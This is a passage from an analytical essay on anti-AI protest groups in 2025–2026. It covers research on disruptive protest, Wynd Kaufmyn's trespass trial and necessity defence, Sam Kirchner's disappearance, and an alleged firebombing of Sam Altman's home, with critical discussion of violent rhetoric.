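Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates attach to the danger and their willingness to take drastic measures. Kaufmyn wants to close that gap. She told reporters in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and asked what they would do if they believed it. Her question is a good one for people who privately expect a catastrophe and carry on with their careers. But urgency only gives them a reason to look for a tactic that works, and doesn't show that blocking a door is one.

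Stop AI must be hoping that its blockades attract attention, because they can hardly raise OpenAI's costs. A handful of people can close a door for an hour or two, and the company can call the police. Someone who accepts jail for a belief is evidently sincere, which makes the warning more credible than another open letter. An arrest also leads to a trial, which gives journalists a story and the activists a chance to address a jury. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had won attention around the world and were the reason Altman received a subpoena.

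Some evidence supports him. Only one news outlet attended Kaufmyn's press conference before her trial, but when she went to jail in August 2026, the news reached readers in Britain and India. However, she was jailed soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when editors had other reasons to want stories about dangerous AI.

Stop AI modelled its approach on climate groups in Britain. Morgan compares it with Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and Kaufmyn said that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring Stop AI and helping it adopt what they call "regenerative culture", in which activists look after one another so they can keep going. After Kirchner's breakdown with the group, this may be the most useful thing Stop AI could learn from them.

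The climate groups' record is harder to judge. Just Stop Oil formed in 2022 to demand that the British government license no new oil and gas projects. Its supporters blocked roads and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting, and some went to prison. In March 2025 it announced the end of its disruptive campaign and claimed that its demand had become government policy. The Labour Party had adopted such a policy before it won the 2024 election, but many lawful campaigners had asked for the same thing, and Labour's leaders publicly condemned the group. Extinction Rebellion announced at the start of 2023 that it would temporarily move away from public disruption as its main tactic and try to assemble larger crowds.

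Just Stop Oil is a doubtful guide for Stop AI for two reasons. Its demand was narrow, and one government could meet it by not issuing licences, whereas Stop AI wants the United States to destroy products that hundreds of millions of people use. The British activists also caused far more disruption than Stop AI ever has, and some of them went to prison for years as a result.

Stop AI says on its website that history shows non-violent movements can win quickly when enough people take part. The usual evidence for this is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Stop AI's 3.5% target comes from Chenoweth's later observation that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population was actively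 taking part.

This is fairly good evidence for avoiding violence. It is much weaker evidence about blockades, because the non-violent campaigns also used strikes, boycotts and lawful marches. The campaigns were trying to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, and most people in those countries could see what they were suffering. A group that can assemble about 20 people has also not tested what happens when 12 million take part.

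### Research on disruptive protest

The most relevant study, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024), examined British public opinion around one of Just Stop Oil's largest actions. Over four days in November 2022, the group's supporters climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway that circles London, and stopped traffic. The study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the action about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group.

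People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more. In the whole sample, support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Social scientists call this a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing makes its moderate wing more popular.

A rise of 2.6 points represents about 37 people in a sample of that size. If the two surveys had used separate random samples, the margin of error on the change would have been around 3.7 points, more than the change itself. Asking the same people twice makes the comparison more precise, and the link between individuals' awareness and their support is better evidence than the overall rise.

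Even so, the survey had no comparison group unaffected by the blockade. The United Nations climate conference in Egypt opened the same week, so people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change. Either could have made them warmer towards Friends of the Earth. The result is encouraging for radicals, but it doesn't show that the blockade caused the change.

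*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. The researchers kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what participants read about a more radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed more reasonable by contrast, and participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not produce the effect.

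That last finding is awkward for Stop AI, whose aims are much more radical than its methods. It wants to outlaw every model as capable as GPT-4, but its members protest by sitting on the ground and singing. Locking a door may be too mild a tactic to make PauseAI look moderate, and the experiments don't show how radical a tactic must be to have that effect.

Earlier experiments are more discouraging. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff presented people with protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. The more extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five of the six, they also reduced support for the movement's cause, largely regardless of people's earlier opinions. Participants considered the actions immoral and felt they had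 less in common with the protesters.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's participants judged a movement by its own extreme actions, whereas Simpson, Willer and Feinberg also showed people a moderate group. A radical group can therefore become less popular while making a moderate group in the same movement more popular. Someone who knows the movement only from a news item about chained doors has no moderate group to compare it with, and may like the cause less as a result.

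If this pattern holds for AI, the gains from Stop AI's protests would go to PauseAI, which has publicly disowned Stop AI. A member who cares only about slowing the companies down could be satisfied with that. But Stop AI needs 3.5% of the population to join its civil disobedience, and it can't recruit that many people if its protests make it unpopular. Just Stop Oil's admirers seldom mention this problem.

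All of these studies are also limited because they measured what people said in surveys, mostly soon after reading about a protest. Companies and legislators don't always follow public opinion, and a tactic can work even if most people dislike it. Americans generally disapproved of the civil rights movement's sit-ins and Freedom Rides at the time, but the movement still won. Stop AI can fairly point to that history, although the protesters of the 1960s had mass support among Black Americans and could put direct economic pressure on segregated businesses.

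Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI protest, and the results might differ. Blocking an office door should provoke less anger than blocking a motorway because it inconveniences AI workers rather than commuters, but for the same reason most people will never hear of it. This makes a radical flank effect less likely, since the effect depends on the public knowing about the radical group.

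The nearest substitute is PauseAI's recruitment figures. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The figures are PauseAI's own and don't come from an experiment, but jumps of that size suggest that alarming news from inside the companies recruits far more people than anything protesters have done outside them.

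Disruption can reach a wide audience when it is well staged. Pull the Plug, a British group that Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken helped to start, has about 300 members and favours direct action. One member climbed on a chair at a London AI conference and gave a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in the *Washington Post*. But likes don't measure how many viewers the speech persuaded, or how many were already worried about AI.

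### Twenty people and several hundred

Trazzi's campaign, Stop the AI Race, organised a march on Saturday 11 July 2026 from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The crowd was far larger than Stop AI's. Financial Express puts it at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* takes its lower figure from the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed the crowd crossing a drawbridge behind a banner.

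Students, AI workers and longtime residents took part, with signs ranging from "AI is a weapon of mass destruction" to "Stop slop". According to Hindustan Times, Trazzi's campaign wanted countries, including China, to agree to stop training more powerful models. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety. This would require much less of the public than Stop AI's programme.

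It is tempting to conclude that lawful marches work better than blockades. The campaigns' other events show why that would be a mistake.

| Date (2026) | Event | Organiser | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London march | Pull the Plug and PauseAI | 300 at its peak |
| 21 March | March past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Stop the AI Race | A few dozen to nearly 200 |
| June | Press conferences at City Hall | Stop AI | About 20 |
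| 11 July | March past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race | Over 200 to about 400 |
| 17 September | March past OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen to several dozen |

Stop the AI Race used the same lawful tactic in July and September, but its turnout fell by about nine tenths. The July march was on a Saturday. The September protest was on a Thursday morning, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the start. Timing probably matters a great deal, since even the surge of concern after Coxon's resignation didn't draw a large crowd on a working day. "Freeze AI Now", backed by unions and national organisations, drew a similar number to OpenAI's office on a Tuesday in October.

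Stop AI's figure of about 20 comes from two lawful press conferences, so it doesn't measure support for blockades. Kaufmyn had learned the date of her court appearance only the Thursday before one of them. A blockade also needs fewer people than a march. Six people willing to go to jail can close a door, so crowd size is a poor measure of a blockade's success.

The groups also have different contacts. Trazzi could draw on a network of AI safety supporters that Stop AI has spent two years antagonising. PauseAI members joined the March crowd, and Holly Elmore gave a speech. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes that crowd as mostly men and nearly all white, carrying signs full of in-jokes, and argues that the movement needs a broader base. Money may matter too. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that a shortage of funds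 makes grassroots groups too cautious to act on opportunities.

The two approaches also overlap. Trazzi first became known through his hunger strike, and Reichstadter joined the March protest, as Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports. The strikes may have helped give Trazzi the reputation and contacts he needed to organise lawful marches. If so, some of the July turnout was due to drastic tactics, though nobody can say how much.

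Turnout doesn't show whether a march succeeded, and by July neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had directly responded to Trazzi's demand. Aleesa Carbo, a student who marched, told the *Chronicle* that demonstrations alone might not be enough but could encourage people to contact their representatives. Campaigners could test this by asking marchers a few weeks later whether they had done so. They could test a blockade much as Ostarek and colleagues tested Just Stop Oil's, by surveying the same people before and after it, preferably both in San Francisco and in a similar city without a blockade.

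## The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn and the necessity defence

Stop AI wanted trials as well as blockades. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Ellen said that once a court held the protesters in custody, they would plead necessity, the claim that they had broken the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. If they won, they would go back to blocking doors, which Ellen hoped they could then do at AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content", or at least at OpenAI until it stopped causing harm.

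An acquittal by one jury doesn't bind the next, so prosecutors could have charged the same people again after their next blockade. Police could still have removed them, and OpenAI could have sued them for damages. At best, a few acquittals might have persuaded the district attorney that such cases weren't worth bringing.

By late 2025 the defendants had a more modest aim. KQED reported that they readily admitted blocking OpenAI's business and wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI said it would be the first time anyone had asked "a jury of normal people" about the threat of extinction. They could achieve this even if convicted, provided the jury heard about extinction. That depended largely on the necessity defence, because what AI might do in future has little bearing on whether somebody trespassed.

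### What the defence requires

California's judges explain the defence to juries in a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Defendants must prove six things:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Their acts created no greater danger than the one they avoided.
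4. They actually believed that they had to act as they did to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed this too.
6. They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a defendant claiming necessity must show only that each of the six elements is more likely than not. The defence fails if any one of them isn't proved. It also doesn't deny the crime. In *People v. Waters*, a 1985 case about an escaped prisoner published by Counsel Stack, a California appeal court treated necessity as a public policy reason not to punish someone, which matters only after the prosecution has proved the offence. Kaufmyn therefore gave up little by admitting what she had done.

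Many defendants never get to put the defence to a jury, because a judge can refuse it unless there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept it. Lexplug's *People v. Miceli* summarises an appeal in which the court upheld a judge's refusal because the defendant had a legal alternative and hadn't shown that complaining to the police would have been futile. Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing* (2025) describes a similar refusal in the trial of the animal-rights activist Zoe Rosenberg over chickens at a slaughterhouse. California lets people rescue an overheated animal from an unattended car, but the judge would not extend that principle to poultry.

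The notes to the jury instruction cite a case that fits the defence much better. A homeless man broke a ban on sleeping in parks, and an appeal court held that the jury should have heard his necessity defence because he couldn't afford to sleep anywhere else. The harm was immediate and his offence directly prevented it, neither of which is obviously true of a blockade at an AI company.

### From the first charges to the verdict

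Two other members, Kirchner and Reichstadter, received a trial date before Kaufmyn did. Stop AI announced that they would go on trial on 6 January 2025 for blocking the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September 2024 and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. The group expected a postponement, and several followed. In the meantime, prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours over the blockade of 22 February 2025.

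The defence wanted Sam Altman as a witness, and on 3 November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office took a subpoena to him on stage. The office said Altman was a potential witness in a criminal case. The moderator stopped the investigator from reaching Altman, according to The Express Tribune. The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Sam Altman Ambushed Onstage* reports that Altman never took the papers, but that a subpoena can be valid in California even if the recipient refuses to touch it. Gazetteer SF's *A table divided* reports that Altman also told the audience AI "could go really wrong", which is roughly what the defence would have wanted him to tell a jury.

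Altman's lawyers tried to have the subpoena thrown out. At a hearing on 21 November, which Kirchner missed, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. Outside the court, Reichstadter said he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" because his children's lives were at stake, according to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025). The court moved the trial to 5 December and then to 29 January. Gazetteer SF later reported that the subpoena had failed in December. Kaufmyn hoped her lawyers could reissue it, but there is no sign that Altman testified.

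Altman's absence may not have mattered much. Kaufmyn could already cite his public remark that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us", and more testimony from him about the danger would not have shown that chaining a door was necessary.

Kaufmyn stood trial in San Francisco Superior Court before Judge Michael Begert, the first Stop AI member to do so in the city. She faced up to a year in jail but guessed that she would get about 30 days. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, argued necessity and called Stuart Russell as an expert witness. According to IBTimes UK, Russell argued that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to provide rigorous safety guarantees.

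On 9 June 2026 prosecutors announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) lists them as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last charge does not require a riot, because the same section of the Penal Code also covers people who refuse to leave an unlawful assembly. Nobody has accused the protesters of violence.

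Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) mentions necessity. But IBTimes UK and David Krueger both say that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's argument. If they are right, Judge Begert, unlike Rosenberg's judge, let the jury consider the defence. That would have been a success for Stop AI, which had wanted ordinary people to consider the risk of extinction in court.

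### The sentence and the cases still open

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, starting on 14 August. Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that she would serve only seven, because each day in jail counted as two. Kaufmyn also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

Reports differ on how many convictions remain. Mishaan said after the sentencing that Judge Begert had dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues". This is compatible with the prosecutors' announcement, because a judge can dismiss a count after a jury has convicted on it. The law against interfering with a business also exempts constitutionally protected activity, so that count was more open to a First Amendment challenge than the others.

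News reports in August still listed all four offences, apparently because they relied on what prosecutors had said in June. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* named interference with a business among the charges that had put Kaufmyn in jail. The information about the dismissal comes only from her lawyer, Mishaan, who was in a good position to know. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts, and three of those convictions probably still stand.

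Several outlets also called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for protesting against AI. This is true only if "jailed" means serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had already been held without bond in San Francisco County Jail after his arrest in December 2025.

Mishaan said she would challenge Kaufmyn's stay-away order, but there is no report of an appeal against the convictions. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to appeal a misdemeanour conviction, so if Kaufmyn didn't file an appeal in the summer of 2026, it is probably too late. There is also no report of a verdict in Reichstadter's case. Kirchner still faced charges when he disappeared. If prosecutors charge the four people whom police cited outside Anthropic in November 2026, Stop AI could have another chance to argue necessity.

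### Why the defence probably failed

Juries don't explain their verdicts, so any account of why this one rejected the defence is analysis rather than fact. Kaufmyn had little trouble with some elements of the defence. She plainly believed what she said, and she had done nothing to create the danger. The blockade was peaceful and the office was closed, although a chained door can endanger people inside if there is a fire.

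Russell's evidence would have helped most with the fifth element, since a belief looks more reasonable when a leading expert shares much of it. Kaufmyn also did not have to prove that AI would probably kill everyone, since even a 10% chance that a building is about to explode is an emergency. Stop AI's claim that extinction is more than 99% likely was therefore much stronger than its defence needed.

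The three weakest points were probably imminence, the lawful alternatives and whether a blockade could prevent the harm.

According to the jury instruction's notes, necessity concerns a harm in the immediate future. In November 2025, Kaufmyn forecast that the danger was one to three years away, so even the earliest date was about 21 months after the blockade. Ellen's doubts that AGI could arrive within a year help the defence even less, because a prosecutor could have used them to suggest that Stop AI's own organisers saw no immediate emergency.

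Kaufmyn's side could answer that people have to act well before the disaster, while they can still prevent it, because nobody can reverse human extinction. This is a sensible way to think about the risk, but it makes the second element harder to prove, because if disaster is years away, there is time to lobby, sue and vote.

According to the San Francisco District Attorney, police had also offered the protesters a lawful alternative, which was to protest on the pavement a few feet away. Pavement protests had not stopped OpenAI, but neither had blockades, and the law doesn't treat a lawful method as inadequate just because it hasn't worked yet. Kaufmyn turned to City Hall after the trial, which also suggests that a lawful route was open.

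The hardest question may have been how chaining a door shut would save lives. OpenAI trains its models in data centres, which keep running when an office is closed on a Saturday. Ellen had called a blockade a way to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and said that stopping AI would take many communities working together. That is a reasonable account of a protest, but it makes each blockade a small part of a long campaign. A juror could believe everything Russell said about AI and still think the blockade did nothing to prevent the harm.

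Kaufmyn said she wanted to "sound the alarm". An alarm can save lives without putting out the fire because it tells people about a danger they don't know about and can escape at once. By February 2025, however, the heads of the leading AI companies had already signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, and anyone persuaded by the blockade would still have had to help win a ban.

In the post, Ellen had suggested basing the defence instead on harm that OpenAI was already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes, and had said that members would testify about more than extinction. This largely solves the problem of imminence but not the other two problems, because people harmed by a product can sue its maker or ask for a new law, and locking an office door doesn't take ChatGPT offline.

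Later events could not have helped Kaufmyn much, because under the instruction, the jury had to consider what a reasonable person would have believed when she acted. That was 17 months before the attack on Hugging Face, which came a month after the verdict. Her supporters might reasonably think that the attack would have made a jury in August more frightened.

### What happened in the climate cases

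Ellen noted in the post that climate activists had used the necessity defence "with mixed results". Their best-known American success is weaker than it first appears. In 2016 police arrested 13 people, including Al Gore's daughter Karenna, for protesting against a gas pipeline in Boston's West Roxbury area. Some had climbed into the construction trench. The defendants planned to call the climate scientist James Hansen and the campaigner Bill McKibben as experts, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Massachusetts v. West Roxbury Protesters*.

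They never got the chance, because prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions before the ruling in March 2018. The Climate Disobedience Center, which supported the defendants, compared the infractions to a parking ticket. The reduction also ended the defendants' right to a jury. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let each defendant explain why they had acted, then found all 13 not responsible.

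It isn't certain that the Boston judge acquitted the 13 pipeline protesters because of necessity. The Rural Blog (2018) quotes a *Boston Herald* report that she agreed with their argument that they had needed to act against climate change. Common Dreams' *Judge Drops Charges Against 13 Who Argued Pipeline Civil Disobedience Action Was* (2018) attributes this account to one of the protesters' lawyers. But EcoWatch's *Boston Judge Acquits 13 Pipeline Protesters in Groundbreaking Decision* relays *The Independent*'s report that an unnamed member of the court's staff denied that necessity was the reason. The newspaper and the lawyer are probably more reliable than an anonymous employee, and the judge had reportedly been inclined to allow the defence.

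WBUR's *Judge Rules Boston Climate Change Protest A Legal 'Necessity'* (2018) called the decision "potentially landmark", but the ruling gave later defendants little to rely on, because a trial judge in Massachusetts can't bind a court in California. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet hostile to the protesters, argued with some justification that the acquittal wasn't surprising when so little was at stake. The pipeline protesters also had a stronger case than Kaufmyn on one element of the defence, because standing in a trench does stop the digging for a while.

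A case in Washington state is more like hers. In 2014 five activists, later known as the Delta Five, blocked an oil train at a rail yard in Everett. At their trial in 2016, the judge let experts testify about climate change but then told the jury not to consider necessity, because the defendants hadn't shown that they lacked reasonable legal alternatives. The jury convicted them of trespassing and acquitted them of obstructing the train. If Kaufmyn's jury did consider necessity, her defence got further than theirs.

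British juries have both acquitted and convicted climate activists. In 2019 a London jury cleared Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and David Durant of all charges after a protest. Common Dreams' *'Huge Moment for Justice'* (2019) reports that Hallam had argued necessity. In 2025 a Manchester jury convicted four Just Stop Oil supporters after a three-week trial. In Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others* (2025), the judge said they wanted to cause massive disruption to win media attention and force the government to act, because they were dissatisfied with "lawful democratic means". A prosecutor could describe Stop AI's strategy similarly, though its blockades are far less disruptive.

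Defendants can be acquitted without a necessity defence. Dorf on Law recounts that a court in Utah acquitted animal-rights activists who had taken two piglets. Jurors can decline to convict people they sympathise with, and nobody can make them explain why. The jury's sympathy may have been Kaufmyn's best chance, but it depends on who is on the jury and gives later defendants no rule to cite.

### What the two sides made of the verdict

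District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She also praised the police for trying to accommodate the protest, and the offer of the pavement supports her on this. Her claim about safety is weaker, because her office described a padlocked door and people sitting in front of it but didn't say whom they had endangered. Michael Foley, who prosecuted the case, kept closer to the evidence when he thanked the jurors for staying focused on the facts and the law.

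Kaufmyn was surprised that the jury convicted her on every count after hearing Russell, and said it made her "disappointed in humans". But jurors could accept his warning and still convict her, because he was an expert on AI, not on whether blockades work. Russell said afterwards that she "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished". He thought it more unreasonable to let private companies create substantial risks for their own gain. His criticism applies to the law as much as to the verdict, since a jury in a trespass case can't decide what OpenAI may build.

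Krueger said Kaufmyn "could go down in history as the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV. Parks, however, broke a segregation rule that she wanted to abolish, and the boycott that followed had mass support. Kaufmyn does not object to the law of trespass and broke it to draw attention to a different issue. She has more in common with earlier anti-nuclear protesters, and had already spent short periods in jail for protests over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts.

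In a recorded message from jail that Democracy Now! broadcast, Kaufmyn said that the heads of the technology companies didn't care about other people because they expected to be "uploaded and made immortal". Mind uploading is a transhumanist hope, and she treats it as the reason the companies accept the risk. Her remark is the clearest sign that a leader of Stop AI shares part of Torres's critique. But she didn't mention TESCREAL, and one remark doesn't commit the group to rejecting all seven ideologies.

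## The disappearance of Sam Kirchner and the dispute over violence

Kaufmyn went to jail for a peaceful protest. One of her co-defendants, Sam Kirchner, disappeared in November 2025 after his colleagues in Stop AI warned police that he might hurt people who worked on AI. No attack followed. In April 2026, a young man who had joined the online forums of both Stop AI and PauseAI allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Critics see both cases as evidence that telling people AI will kill everyone makes violence seem justified.

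### The quarrel inside Stop AI

Kirchner was 27 and had a background in mechanical and electrical engineering. According to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he had moved from Seattle to San Francisco, worked as a delivery driver and spent four months in a homeless shelter. Friends said that they had believed his many public commitments to nonviolence, but also that he could be hotheaded. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister.

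On Sunday 16 November, Kirchner argued with other members at a planning meeting about the wording of messages for a demonstration. Kaufmyn and Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, said Kirchner walked out and told them he would carry out his idea alone. Hall said Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault but said she went to hospital with Hall, who later showed a reporter his discharge form. The form supports Hall's claim that he needed treatment, but doesn't establish who hit him. Kirchner's account is unknown.

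Hall recalled that Kirchner apologised the next day but also said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that the last time a friend saw Kirchner, he said it was too late for nonviolence. Both remarks are second-hand, but they are similar in substance.

Members called the police that Monday, according to Hall and Kaufmyn, but the call had no result. The group then dealt with the matter privately for several days. In a public statement on 22 November, Stop AI said it had kept Kirchner away from its funds, told police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and expelled him. It also said that he had accepted responsibility for the assault and that it had not considered him an immediate threat until he disappeared.

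City Journal gives a more alarming version, in which the victim, another member, had refused to let Kirchner buy a weapon with the group's money. In its statement, Stop AI said only that the victim feared he might get one. Unless City Journal had another source, it reported the victim's fear as Kirchner's stated purpose.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over the February blockade, and a judge issued a bench warrant for his arrest. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked. He had left his laptop and phone but taken his bicycle. They contacted the police again and warned the major American AI companies.

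Just before 11 a.m., police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. WIRED reported that a police scanner recording included the suspect's name and an allegation that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI told employees to stay indoors and, when they left, to remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

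The most serious allegation is that Kirchner threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". It comes from people who called the police that day, according to a *San Francisco Standard* report recounted by Techdirt. Police warned that he could be armed and dangerous. Stop AI wrote the next day that it knew of no specific threat, and that when it was last in contact with him it had not believed he had a weapon. No court has tested the callers' account, so it remains an allegation.

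Kaufmyn and another friend suspected that Kirchner had gone camping. He was still missing in July 2026, and there are no later reports of him being found. No attack followed, but that doesn't show whether he ever planned one, changed his mind or came to harm.

Stop AI did the right thing by reporting its own founder, even though this obviously hurt its reputation. With hindsight, it should also have warned the companies on Monday, when it was already worried enough to call the police. An adviser to the group later wrote of feeling responsible for not noticing that Kirchner might act out to this extent.

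### The attack on Altman's home

The second case involves an actual attack, although the accused man denies the charges. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, report that the authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing an incendiary device at Altman's San Francisco home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, which briefly set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt.

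Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that discussed humanity's "impending extinction", threatened Altman and encouraged others to pursue other named targets. The document also allegedly listed AI executives' names and addresses, according to Rodríguez's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

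California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson, and attempted criminal threats. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that these charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges of damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts a petrol bomb as a firearm. An official promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026), but none of these charges is a terrorism offence.

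Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and accused prosecutors of overcharging him to please a billionaire. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". The mental health crisis described by the defense would not rule out planning.

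In July, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. There is no report of its outcome.

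In June, police were also trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The call alone is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

### His links to PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. WTOP News' *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026) reports that, according to PauseAI, none explicitly called for violence but one was flagged as "ambiguous". Goldman quotes a post from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

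That post is ambiguous, because campaigners use much the same words to get people to write to Congress. But it shows that he was still active on the server four months before the attack, so his contact with PauseAI did not end two years earlier.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said that the server was public and separate from her organisation's own channels, and that the suspect had gone no further in the process for new volunteers. Liron Shapira, a podcast host and PauseAI member, called the suspect a member only "in the sense that they joined the Discord", but accepted that the suspect supported PauseAI's mission.

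Stop AI said Moreno-Gama joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after someone gave him a firm yes.

Both groups are therefore right that he wasn't formally a member, but he evidently looked for people who shared his fears and found both groups. In their denials, they answer the charge that they sent him, but not Weiss-Blatt's charge that the ideas they spread helped to radicalise him.

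### The case against apocalyptic rhetoric

Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocated violence, but argues that prominent people can radicalise frightened followers without asking them to hurt anyone. To someone who believes AI is about to kill everyone, almost anything that might stop it looks like a small sacrifice. She had raised the concern well before either case. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

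Her Techdirt article contains some damning evidence. In September 2024, Guido Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". In a tweet about OpenAI, he claimed, "These people want to see you dead." Reichstadter never attacked anyone, and his own protests were nonviolent, but the first remark goes far beyond a warning about technology.

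Kirchner's remarks on a podcast in October 2024 show how belief in imminent extinction can weaken restraint. He said that he and his colleagues didn't care about their criminal records, because a record wouldn't matter if they were all going to be dead soon. He was talking about sit-ins, but the same reasoning would make the penalty for a much worse crime seem unimportant. Stop AI's claim that extinction was more than 99% likely probably made this worse, because it left little hope that ordinary life would continue.

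Weiss-Blatt's examples also include both claims about risk, such as "AI may kill everyone," and accusations that particular people want this to happen, such as "These people want to see you dead." There is no good evidence for the accusations, and campaigners can drop them without weakening the claims about risk.

Torres's critique of AI safety carries a similar danger. Stop AI's account called Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer". "Pro-extinction" closely resembles Torres's charge of pro-extinctionism, though there is no proof that Stop AI took it from Torres. Even if Habryka wanted digital beings to replace us eventually, this wouldn't make him a murderer.

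### How activists answer

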